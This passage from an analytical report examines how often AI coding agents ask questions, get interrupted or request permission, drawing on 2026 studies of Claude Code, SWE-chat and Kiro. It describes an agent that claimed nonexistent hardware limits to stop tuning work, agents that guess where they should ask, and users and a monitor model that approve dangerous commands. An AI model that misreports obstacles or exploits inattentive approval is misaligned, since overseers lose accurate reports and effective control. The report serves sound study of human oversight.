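| Halted while waiting | The user stops the turn during a plan review, permission request or question | Include it in pauses, but report it separately so that readers can compare it with studies that call it an interruption |
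| Correction during work | The user sends a correction and the agent continues without stopping | Leave it out of both pauses and interruptions |
| Request without a user decision | The request fails, the session closes or the interface crashes before the user answers | Leave it out of refusals, and state whether the pause count includes it |

Plan reviews should be reported separately within the "halted while waiting" category, because they may make up a large share of the stops that SWE-chat counts as interruptions.

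## Why fewer pauses can mean better judgment or worse

An agent may pause less often because it has stopped asking needless questions, or because it now guesses where it used to ask. Even an accurate count of pauses doesn't distinguish the two, so judging whether the agent paused at the right moments requires a standard for when it should ask.

### The ask-or-act rule

Suppose an agent has a best guess about what the user wants. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. Acting on the guess has an expected loss of *pL*. Asking costs *c* and, if the answer settles the matter, nothing more. Asking therefore pays when:

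*pL* > *c*

Equivalently, *p* must exceed *c* ÷ *L*. In the invented examples below, an interruption takes two minutes of a developer's time.

| Decision | Chance the guess is wrong | Loss if wrong (minutes) | Expected loss from guessing (minutes) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to call a helper function | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | Guess |
| Which date format an export should use | 20% | 30 | 6 | Ask |
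| Whether an old database is safe to delete | 0.5% | 3,000 | 15 | Ask |

The only question the agent should skip is the one about the function name, even though that is what it is least sure about. An agent that asked whenever it was less than 75% sure would ask about the name but delete the database without checking.

An early version of this rule guided LookOut, a Microsoft program that Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned each option one value if the user wanted the service and another if not, then weighted the values by the estimated probability. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action, but it is worse than taking a wanted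 one immediately. This produces two probability thresholds, with inaction best below the lower one, asking best between them, and acting best above the higher one.

The *pL* > *c* rule simplifies this scheme. It drops the option of doing nothing, since the user has already assigned the task, and it uses the same *c* for a question whatever the answer turns out to be. For the date format, the agent then acts if it is at least about 93% confident (1 − 2 ÷ 30) and asks otherwise. Horvitz's version is more flexible. It treats an unwanted action as more harmful when the user is concentrating on something else, and LookOut's users could set the values or the thresholds themselves.

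*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule for language-model agents, based on decision theory from the 1960s. The agent compares the expected value of its best action now with the expected value of its best action after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The rule also covers answers that resolve only part of the uncertainty. For example, if an answer to the date-format question would prevent only a quarter of the expected loss, it would save 1.5 minutes and the question would no longer be worth asking.

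Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and varied the penalty for asking a question. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence reached a fixed level, which needed retuning for each task and penalty.

The loss *L* also depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested REVOIR, a method that simulates the user's likely replies before choosing whether to ask. REVOIR answered ambiguous factual questions for a user simulated by a language model. In one configuration, it asked 4.4 clarifying questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked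 2.2 and received 1.3 corrections. Its answers scored about the same in both conditions (0.55 and 0.57 out of 1), so asking half as often was sensible when the user could correct mistakes.

In the same study, fewer questions also went with worse results. Standard reasoning agents built on GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, especially at higher reasoning effort, and their answers were substantially less correct than REVOIR's. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that these models use their extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they need more information. These results come from question answering with simulated users, so they may not apply to coding.

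### Three quantities behind one rate

The share of turns with a pause depends on three quantities. Let *q* be the share of turns that warrant a pause, *h* the chance that the agent asks in such a turn, and *f* the chance that it asks in a turn that doesn't warrant one. The pause rate *r* is then:

*r* = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*

The agent also misses a warranted pause in a share *q*(1 − *h*) of turns, and the formula for *r* does not include these misses. Each case below starts from the same baseline and changes the agent in a different way.

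| Case | *q* | *h* | *f* | Pause rate | Missed warranted pauses (share of all turns) | Share of pauses that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 10.5% | 4% | 57% |
| Better discrimination | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 8.9% | 2% | 90% |
| Worse judgment | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 8.4% | 7% | 36% |
| Better use of available information | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 7.8% | 2% | 39% |

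Every change lowers the pause rate. The agent with worse judgment pauses slightly less often than the one with better discrimination, but it misses 3.5 times as many warranted pauses. A team that treated a lower rate as a sign of better judgment would choose the worse agent.

Reading the questions the agents asked isn't enough to tell which has better judgment. For the agent that uses information better, 39% of pauses are warranted, compared with 36% for the other, so users of either agent would find most of its questions unnecessary. The agents differ more clearly in the turns where they didn't ask. The agent with better judgment should have asked in 2% of those turns, and the other in 7%.

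The ask-or-act rule helps explain why these quantities change. An overconfident agent might put the chance of choosing the wrong date format at 3% when it is 20%. It would expect to lose only 0.9 minutes by guessing, so it would go ahead without asking, which lowers *h*. An agent that recognises when a mistake would waste little time will ask fewer needless questions, which lowers *f*.

An agent can lower *q* by finding the answer itself. If it checks the date format in last month's export, the chance of a wrong guess drops to almost zero and a pause is no longer warranted. But *q* also falls without any improvement in the agent when users write clearer instructions or assign easier tasks, or when backups make mistakes easier to undo. Changing the settings can also reduce permission requests without changing the model's judgment.

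In a second test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, an agent prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about 50% of these preferences, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. When it could learn from examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59%. An agent trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many. An agent can therefore ask fewer questions and get better results, partly because it chooses its questions better and partly because it starts with more information.

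### Agents that share one person's attention

The basic rule applies to one agent at a time. But a person may supervise several agents at once, and answering one agent's question delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation for agents that can also look for the missing information themselves.

In the model, each agent has one task that lacks one piece of information. For example, an agent handling a purchase might not know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may or may not appear in the records of earlier orders. In each period, the agent can search those records, do a unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working until the answer arrives. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws the question.

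The person is available in each period with a fixed probability and can answer one question at a time. Delays, searches, notifications and answers all carry penalties. In the model, every answer and successful search is correct, and the probabilities are known in advance.

Wang and colleagues first consider a single agent with no other work left. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. The best policy has two thresholds, both based on the number of failed searches. One determines when the agent should ask, and the other determines when it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. With a question pending and the person away, another search is worthwhile if:

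chance that the search succeeds × (cost of an answer + cost of one period's delay ÷ chance that the person is available) > cost of the search

In one example, the records have a 60% chance of containing the information, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. A delay of one period and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After four failures, the chance is about 4.3%, and another search is still worthwhile because its expected benefit of 0.13 exceeds the 0.1 penalty. After five failures, the expected benefit is only 0.07, so the agent should stop searching.

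The threshold for asking depends on the penalty for notifying the person. In the same example, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six if it is 60. The agent can avoid this penalty only before it asks, so either threshold can come first.

One might expect an agent with other work to ask later, because it has something useful to do in the meantime. Wang and colleagues show that it can be better off asking sooner. In a simpler version of the example, the records contain the information half the time and a single search settles whether they do. A notification costs 1, and the other costs are unchanged. Working through the model gives these expected total costs:

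| Remaining work | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no work left should search first, while an agent with one unit of work left should ask first. The extra unit adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first, because the agent needs another period to do the work whenever the search succeeds. It adds only 0.25 to the cost of asking first, because the agent can work while the person answers. Asking first instead of searching first raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent is no less certain and its judgment is no worse.

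This result extends to agents that can search repeatedly. For these agents, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of answers from the person in at least 88% of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined. But the effect requires an agent that can keep working after it asks, so it doesn't apply when an agent uses Claude Code's question tool, which blocks the agent's loop.

When several agents share one person, that can instead be a reason to ask less. If one agent finds its own answer, the person has more time for the others, so an agent should sometimes search even when searching wouldn't be worthwhile for that agent alone. Wang and colleagues tested this with language-model agents in groups of four, each handling a purchase. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, agents deciding alone never searched and asked 4.0 questions per group. Under a policy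 that took the other agents into account, they made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per group. The agents chose the right supplier every time under both policies. The coordinated policy cost 11% less on average, but the test included only ten groups and the saving varied widely among them.

Wang and colleagues therefore call asking frequency "a poor measure" of how well an agent uses human attention. However, agents in their model never act on a guess. The model can explain why a good agent asks more or less often, but it doesn't cover an agent that guesses instead of asking and gets the task wrong.

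### Records that separate the cases

A pause rate becomes more informative alongside three other records: whether answers changed the work, whether users pushed back after turns without a question, and what experts find when they review a sample of turns. Compared with the baseline, they should usually move in these directions:

| Case | Share of answers that changed the work | Pushback about missing information after turns without a question | Missed questions found by reviewers |
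|---|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination | Higher | Lower | Fewer |
| Worse judgment | Lower | Higher | More |
| Better use of available information | Lower | Lower | Fewer |

An agent can record its best guess before it asks, so that an analyst can compare the guess with the answer. A question can be worth asking even if the answer confirms the guess. If the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong about the date format, four out of five answers will confirm its guess, but asking is still worthwhile. The analyst should compare the share of answers that change the work with *c* ÷ *L*. Questions about the date format stop being worth asking if fewer than one answer in 15 changes the work.

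Even a surprising answer may arrive too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested this by removing information from 84 task variants and supplying it at set points during the agent's work. On a benchmark of short tool-use tasks, agents that started without the goal and never received it succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. That rate was 78% when the goal arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% at three-tenths and 39% at seven-tenths.

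On the same benchmark, information about which data to use lost its value more gradually. On a benchmark of simulated office work, supplying a missing goal earlier or later made no reliable difference. Still, an analyst should record both whether and when the agent asked. Gulati and colleagues also let models ask freely in 300 office-work sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and completed 3% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and completed 11%. These are older models that differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows only that frequent questions don't guarantee success.

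Pushback can reveal wrong guesses in turns where the agent didn't ask, but only some pushback is relevant. "We use Postgres here" corrects something the agent could have asked about, while "the tests still fail" probably reports an ordinary bug. Pushback can also follow a sensible guess. The agent in the earlier table should guess the function name even though it will be wrong 30% of the time. Some wrong guesses get no pushback because the user doesn't notice them or fixes the code without telling the agent.

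Expert review is slower but more direct. Reviewers read a random sample of turns in which the agent asked no question and decide whether it should have. In the worked cases, 500 such turns would contain about 38 missed questions for the agent with worse judgment and about 11 for each of the improved agents. A modest sample is enough to detect that gap if the reviewers are reasonably consistent.

Reviewers should also read a sample of turns in which the agent asked a question, to estimate how many of the questions were needless. Together, the two samples give estimates of *q*, *h* and *f*. If *q* has fallen, running the old and new agents on the same requests can show whether the agent has become better at finding information or users have become clearer. Benchmarks can estimate *h* and *f* with less work because their designers decide in advance which tasks lack information.

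### Whether a warranted pause can be observed

A critic could object that nobody can observe whether a pause was warranted, because the definition depends on expected benefit and a log records only what happened. An agent that deletes a database despite a 0.5% risk of harm would, on average, do no harm 199 times out of 200, and judging by results would make the deletion look reasonable each of those times.

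The objection holds for single turns but is weaker for groups of similar decisions. Researchers can estimate *p* from the share of recorded guesses that turn out to be wrong, and *L* from the time users spend repairing the results. Users can state *c* directly, as in REVOIR, where they set how many words they are willing to read and write per message before a penalty applies.

Showing reviewers only the information the agent had at the time can also keep them from judging its decisions by their results. Reviewers will still disagree about some turns, and a pause that suits a new user may annoy an expert. Evaluators can address this by having two reviewers independently label whether each turn warranted a pause, reporting how often they agree, and repeating the calculation with a higher and a lower penalty for interruptions. If one agent misses fewer warranted pauses than another under every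 reasonable penalty, the comparison doesn't depend on a precise definition of "warranted".

The objection is strongest for rare disasters. For the database, the agent should pause at any risk above about 0.07%, but a sample of 500 turns can't measure a risk that small, so reviewers have to rely on assumptions about the size and likelihood of the loss. Always requiring approval for such actions makes more sense than relying on the agent's estimate and checking it afterwards.

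### Missed requests leave no event

The log doesn't show when an agent should have asked a question but didn't. An agent that picks the wrong database without asking and finishes its work ends the turn with the same `end_turn` as an agent that had nothing to ask. Similarly, if the permission mode allows a risky command, Claude Code records a `config` decision, just as it does for a harmless file read.

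Agents with the same pause rate can therefore miss warranted pauses at very different rates. The agent with worse judgment pauses in 8.4% of turns and misses a warranted pause in 7%. An agent with *q* = 0.04, *h* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05 would also pause in 8.4% of turns but miss a warranted pause in only 0.4%. More of the same log data would not distinguish the two agents.

Developers can have the agent list its assumptions at the end of each turn, which gives reviewers a starting point. But the list will omit any assumption the agent didn't identify, and an overconfident agent is most likely to get those wrong. Reviewers therefore need to sample turns at random, including those where the agent lists no assumptions and the user doesn't complain.

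Sometimes a user's reaction reveals that the agent should have paused, as in the SWE-chat session where the user interrupted an agent that had gone beyond a request to update a README file. If the user had been away from the screen, there would have been no interruption to count.

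## How often coding agents stop to ask in real use

Two large collections of Claude Code sessions give conflicting results on how often the agent asks its user a question. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found more interruptions than questions in SWE-chat.

### Anthropic's rates and reasons

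Anthropic analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and compared how often work stopped on tasks of different complexity. Claude classified the sessions because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting them. The researchers checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. In a related analysis of API traffic, Anthropic gives editing a line of code as an example of minimal complexity and writing a compiler as one of high complexity.

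Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more often as complexity rose, but the increase was smaller. Anthropic charts the rates but doesn't state them in the text. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

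These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with what Anthropic itself reports. In the study, users interrupted about 5% to 9% of turns, depending on their experience, so 7.1% is a plausible rate per turn. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) adds that Claude asks questions roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. Together with Cosmic's figure, this implies that Claude Code asks in about 8% of turns on simple tasks.

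The February study also lists common reasons for each kind of stop:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical context | 32% |
| To ask for test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was too slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clear up a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
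| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To seek approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These shares come from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. Claude examined each stop in context and grouped similar reasons, and the researchers then merged some groups by hand. The columns add up to 92% and 68% because the table leaves out less common reasons.

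Only some interruptions suggest that Claude should have asked a question. Users who interrupt because Claude is slow, or because they already have enough help, aren't supplying information it lacked. In the largest group, 32% of interruptions, users provide context or corrections. If that share also holds for the most complex goals, such interruptions occur in about 2% of those turns. Some supply missing context, which a question might have brought out, but others correct ordinary mistakes.

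### SWE-chat's rates

The SWE-chat sessions come from 589 users who work in public repositories and chose to publish their logs through Entire, a tool that links agent sessions to code changes. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues used only the Claude Code sessions to measure questions and interruptions, so they could compare their results with Anthropic's.

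The sessions fell into three groups by who wrote the code that the developer finally committed: the human alone, the human and the agent together, or the agent almost entirely. The agent asked questions at nearly the same rate in each group, in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts. About half of all prompts were either an interruption or pushback.

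All three rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. The agent kept consulting developers about as often, even as the share of sessions in which it wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%.

The type of work mattered more. Agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written, restructured or connected to another system, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted a test or an explanation of existing code. Code-writing turns also lasted longer, averaging 6.3 minutes compared with 3.5, and led to more interruptions and pushback.

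The overall rate is near 3%, so agents must rarely ask in the remaining turns, which cover debugging, version control and prompts with no clear intent. A request to commit finished work, for instance, gives the agent little to ask about. These turns make up just over half of all prompts, and a rough calculation gives a question rate of 1.5% to 2.5% for them, assuming that Claude Code users have the same mix of prompts as the whole dataset.

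### Why the rates differ

The gap between the studies is much larger for questions than for interruptions:

| | Anthropic, most complex goals | Anthropic, simplest goals | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a question | 16.4% | About 8% (inferred) | 3.0–3.2% |
| Turns with an interruption | 7.1% | Slightly lower | 3.5–5.2% |
| Questions per interruption | 2.3 | Just over 1 (inferred) | About 0.7 |

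The best-supported explanation is that the studies counted different things. SWE-chat's example of a stop for clarification is a call to Claude Code's question tool. The paper also describes every label that a language model assigned, and none marks questions in the agent's own text. SWE-chat's rate therefore appears to cover only questions asked through the tool.

The number of tool calls supports this. Claude Code accounts for 69% of SWE-chat's sessions. If it also accounts for 69% of the roughly 229,000 prompts, a 3.1% question rate means about 4,900 turns with a question. The dataset's 8,601 question-tool calls could account for all of these turns, at an average of 1.8 calls each, even if no questions were asked in prose.

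Anthropic's count probably includes requests written in prose. Its researchers had Claude examine completed turns in context, and a third of the stops were for diagnostic information or for credentials and access. Agents likely make many of these requests in prose ("Please run this on your machine and paste the output") because they don't suit a multiple-choice dialog. The published descriptions suggest that the two studies define a stop differently, but neither study tested how much this affects the rate.

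Classifier errors could also have raised Anthropic's rate. If Claude Code really asked in 3.1% of turns on simple tasks, a classifier that caught 90% of those questions and wrongly flagged just over 5% of the other turns would report a rate of about 8%. Anthropic found a similar bias in another of its labels, where Claude sometimes reported human involvement in API traffic that had none. The same may have happened with clarification questions, but this is conjecture.

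Differences in the tasks probably explain part of the gap. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and about 20 seconds in SWE-chat, which suggests that SWE-chat users gave the agent smaller jobs. The real difference in turn length may be larger, because Anthropic stops timing a turn when Claude asks a question.

But differences in tasks probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if every SWE-chat prompt asked for new or changed code, the question rate would be 6.8%, slightly below the inferred rate for Anthropic's simplest tasks. This comparison is approximate because Baumann and colleagues did not classify tasks by complexity.

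The users also differ. SWE-chat averages about 30 sessions per user, so a few people's habits can affect the results, whereas a later Anthropic sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions came from about 235,000 people. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from Entire's own repository. Its early adopters may also write clearer instructions or tell the agent not to ask. The dataset misses sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, because those logs never reach the public repository.

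Baumann and colleagues did not test whether such differences affect the question rate, so this explanation is also conjecture. SWE-chat users interrupt slightly less often than the users in Anthropic's study, while Claude Code's question rate is less than half of even the inferred rate for simple tasks. This suggests that a difference in users may not fully explain the low question rate, because it would have to reduce questions much more than interruptions. The SWE-chat question rate also stayed steady while the number of repositories grew from about 200 to more than 700, so it is less likely that a few early users caused the low figure.

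Anthropic's data run from late 2025 to early 2026 and SWE-chat's from January to September 2026, so a change in the model or software could have reduced the number of questions. A gradual change would have appeared as a trend in SWE-chat, and there is none, but a sudden change around the start of 2026 remains possible. The datasets overlap only briefly, and the earliest SWE-chat sessions probably come from a small group because Entire did not launch publicly until 10 February.

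Researchers could test the main explanation with SWE-chat's public transcripts by reading the agent's final messages in a random sample of Claude Code turns without a call to the question tool. If about 5% of those turns ended with a necessary question in prose, the total rate would rise to about 8%, matching the inferred rate for Anthropic's simplest tasks. A sample of 1,000 turns would measure a 5% share to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the sample contained almost no prose questions, classification errors or differences in tasks or users would have to explain much more of the gap.

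### What the questions are for

Some questions concern decisions only the user can make. Wang and colleagues give two examples from Codex. An agent building a daily sales report asks which time zone defines a business day, and another working on a checkout asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both answers are business rules, so if existing records don't contain them, more reasoning won't help.

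Anthropic's April article distinguishes questions of preference or intent from gaps that an agent can fill by looking something up. In the February study, 48% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches or to clarify a vague request, and both usually concern intent. Some of the choices may be unnecessary, for example if the existing code already shows which approach the developer prefers.

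In the 33% of stops for diagnostic information, credentials or access, the agent may know exactly what the user wants but be unable to see a test result or log in to a server. A company could eliminate many of these stops without changing the model by giving its agent access to both.

An agent may also ask whether it can stop working. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, studied sessions in which agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics processors. The main goal was to match or beat existing expert-written kernels. The agent asked 35 structured questions across nine Claude Code sessions between June and August 2026, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop.

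Such a question can be reasonable, since further tuning might take days and gain very little, and only the user can say whether that is worthwhile. But the agent also tended to claim limits that did not exist. In one case, it concluded that a hardware constraint prevented a kernel from running faster than 0.84 times the speed of the reference version. After a person questioned this conclusion, the agent reached about 0.95 times.

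An agent may ask permission to give up because it is overconfident that no improvement is possible, so asking more often doesn't necessarily mean it is better at recognising what it doesn't know. A count of question-tool calls doesn't distinguish this kind of request from a question about which time zone to use. Anthropic's list of reasons has no separate entry for requests to give up, so they could fall under choices between approaches or requests for approval.

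These sessions are too unusual to show how common such offers are elsewhere. They involved very difficult optimisation work with a numerical target, and the paper covers only one family of kernels. In ordinary development, where a feature either works or doesn't, an agent may have less reason to ask whether the current result is good enough.

### Instructions that change how often agents ask

Developers can train an agent to ask more often. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. The company's constitution for Claude, which also shapes training, favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" in such cases.

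Anthropic suggests that the higher question rate on complex tasks gives a sense of this training's effect. But it doesn't report a comparison with a similar model that lacked the training, so it is unclear how much of the increase would have occurred anyway because complex tasks raise more questions.

Instructions written for a particular product can have a more predictable effect. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files travel expenses. A company could tell it to flag anything over $100, or never to submit an expense without confirmation. If the same model handled the same 20 receipts, five of them over $100, it would pause five times under the first instruction and 20 times under the second.

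Other features encourage agents to keep working. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a goal mode in Codex, in which the agent plans, acts, tests and reviews its work until it meets set criteria. Claude Code's `/goal` and `/loop` commands serve a similar purpose. Osmani notes that the stopping condition must be something software can measure, such as whether a page becomes interactive in under a second. An aim such as "improve the user experience" gives the agent no clear stopping point.

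Oliaro and colleagues enforced their goal with a Stop hook, a program that runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. If the kernel did not yet meet the target, the hook listed the unmet conditions and sent the agent back to work. This happened 59 times. Without the hook, the agent could have stopped up to 59 more times, in addition to asking its 35 structured questions, although some of those stops would have been claims that the task was finished, not requests for input.

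A hook of this kind might also lead an agent to ask more questions through the tool and fewer in prose. The hook would send the agent back to work before the user could answer a question in prose, but a question asked through the tool would still reach the user. This shift would raise a tool-only count even if the total number of questions fell.

Telling an agent to keep working is usually safe for kernel tuning, because a program can check whether the result is correct and fast enough. It would be risky for the sales report, because the agent could choose the wrong time zone and still pass every test. Question rates are therefore hard to compare unless researchers know which sessions included instructions to persist or to ask. Anthropic reports its question rates by task complexity, and Baumann and colleagues report theirs by coding mode and type of work, so readers can't tell from either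 set of figures how much such instructions matter.

### Two interpretations

Anthropic interprets the rise in questions on complex tasks as evidence that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty and limits its autonomy accordingly. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to ask for guidance, which leaves users to catch their mistakes.

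The two datasets agree more than these interpretations suggest, since agents in both ask more often when there is probably more to decide. In Anthropic's data, the question rate roughly doubles from simple to complex tasks. In SWE-chat, it is 2.5 times as high for writing code as for reviewing it. The datasets differ mainly in how often agents ask overall, and much of that difference may come from how each study counts questions.

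Anthropic's interpretation holds only if the additional questions come when Claude is unsure and the user's answer would help. Other explanations are possible. Users may choose plan mode more often for complex tasks, and Claude Code's instructions encourage questions in that mode. Complex tasks also involve more decisions per turn. If they involve twice as many, a doubled question rate per turn means Claude is no more likely to ask about any given decision. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

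Claude could even perform worse on complex turns while asking twice as often. Suppose a question is warranted in 5% of simple turns and 30% of complex turns. Claude could ask in 8% of simple turns and fail to ask a warranted question in 1% of them, then ask in 16% of complex turns and fail to ask a warranted question in 15% of them. It would then miss warranted questions 15 times as often on complex turns. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the published rates.

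Anthropic also reports that, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell only because staff had stopped noticing failures. But the combined result is weak evidence of whether Claude asked at the right times, because a more capable model would also need less help.

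Baumann and colleagues' interpretation holds only if the question rate is low even after counting questions in prose, and if a meaningful share of pushback comes from decisions that the agent should have raised with the user. That share doesn't have to be large. If a warranted question could have prevented one in ten instances of pushback, agents would be missing such questions in roughly 4.6% of turns, more often than they currently ask through the tool. But the true share could be lower or higher than one in ten, because the pushback label also covers ordinary bugs and changes of mind, and the classifier makes frequent mistakes.

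There is weaker evidence that autonomy is growing *faster* than judgment. Agents wrote nearly all the code in a growing share of sessions, but users did not push back or interrupt noticeably more often. If agents were increasingly failing to ask when they should, corrections would likely have become more common. However, users may have checked the work less carefully as they delegated more, which would hide such a trend.

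Users may also push back often on an agent that has good judgment. When a turn takes 20 seconds, correcting a wrong guess may take the user less effort than answering a question. This is much less likely when a turn lasts an hour, because a wrong assumption near the start could waste most of the work. Comparing the rates for short and long turns would therefore be more informative than looking at the overall rates. An agent with good judgment should ask more often before starting long turns, and users should have to correct fewer wrong assumptions afterwards.

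## What logs of permission requests show

Coding agents request permission far more often than they use a tool to ask questions. In SWE-chat, agents called the question tool about 4 times per 1,000 tool calls. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, asked for permission before 158 of every 1,000 tool calls (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). Users approved almost all of those requests, and the figures for Claude Code are similar.

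### Approval rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, put the approval rate for permission requests at 93%. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97%.

| Product | Published | Requests approved | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | March 2026 | 93% | Permission prompts, period not stated |
| Claude Code | August 2026 | 97% | Permission prompts, period not stated |
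| Kiro's command-line tool | November 2026 | 97.1% | Permission requests in interactive sessions during one week |

If both Claude Code figures count the same thing, refusals fell from 7% to 3% of permission prompts. The fall could be due to better proposals from the model, less attentive users, or a change in how Anthropic labels refusals.

Kiro's users would refuse only four or five requests per 1,000 tool calls. But 13.4% of Kiro sessions began with a setting that runs every tool without asking, so these sessions contribute few or no requests to the approval rate. Their tool calls may still be included in the total used to calculate that Kiro asked before 15.8% of calls. If they are, and if these sessions are of average length, Kiro asked before about 18% of tool calls in the other sessions.

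Claude Code users also turn off many permission prompts, so the approval rate covers only the prompts that remain. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in "bypass permissions" mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands. Many of these rules cover any command that starts Python or another interpreter, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

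### Harmless requests or inattentive users

Users may approve almost everything because almost everything is harmless, or because they have stopped reading. Both produce the same approval rate, as this invented example of 10,000 requests shows:

| | Attentive users | Inattentive users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that should be refused | 250 | 1,000 |
| Of those, refused | 225 | 136 |
| Harmless requests refused | 75 | 164 |
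| Total refused | 300 | 300 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad requests approved | 25 | 864 |

*The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, interprets the 93% figure as a sign that human approval isn't working. That conclusion needs more evidence, because a careful reviewer might also approve most requests. Amazon staff tested a Kiro feature in which a second model reviews actions that the user's rules don't cover. The second model approved roughly 97% of these actions, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. If those judgments were sound, an attentive person would have approved a similar share.

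Dangerous requests also appear to be rare. Anthropic had only 52 examples of dangerous overreach for its March tests, because each one had to come from a real session in which Claude attempted something dangerous and someone identified it.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. They probably do, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Users decline a plan in Claude Code by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them request changes. They may just want a better plan, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't show that users should reject more permission requests.

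Some users may read the request and still be unable to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Eighty reports involved automatic approval, with some overlap between the groups. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often ordinary prompts are unclear.

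*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that learns rules from past approvals could therefore turn a tired user's habit into a standing permission.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

Researchers can test the inattentive-user explanation by showing people a dangerous command and recording whether they refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a special test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

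The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so showing them every command in addition to using auto mode would have added little protection. The sampling error on the 13.6% figure is only about 2 percentage points either way.

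The catch rate also fell during long sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but people who reached 50 prompts may also have been working faster or approving more casually from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomize where in the session the dangerous prompt appears and compare similar testers.

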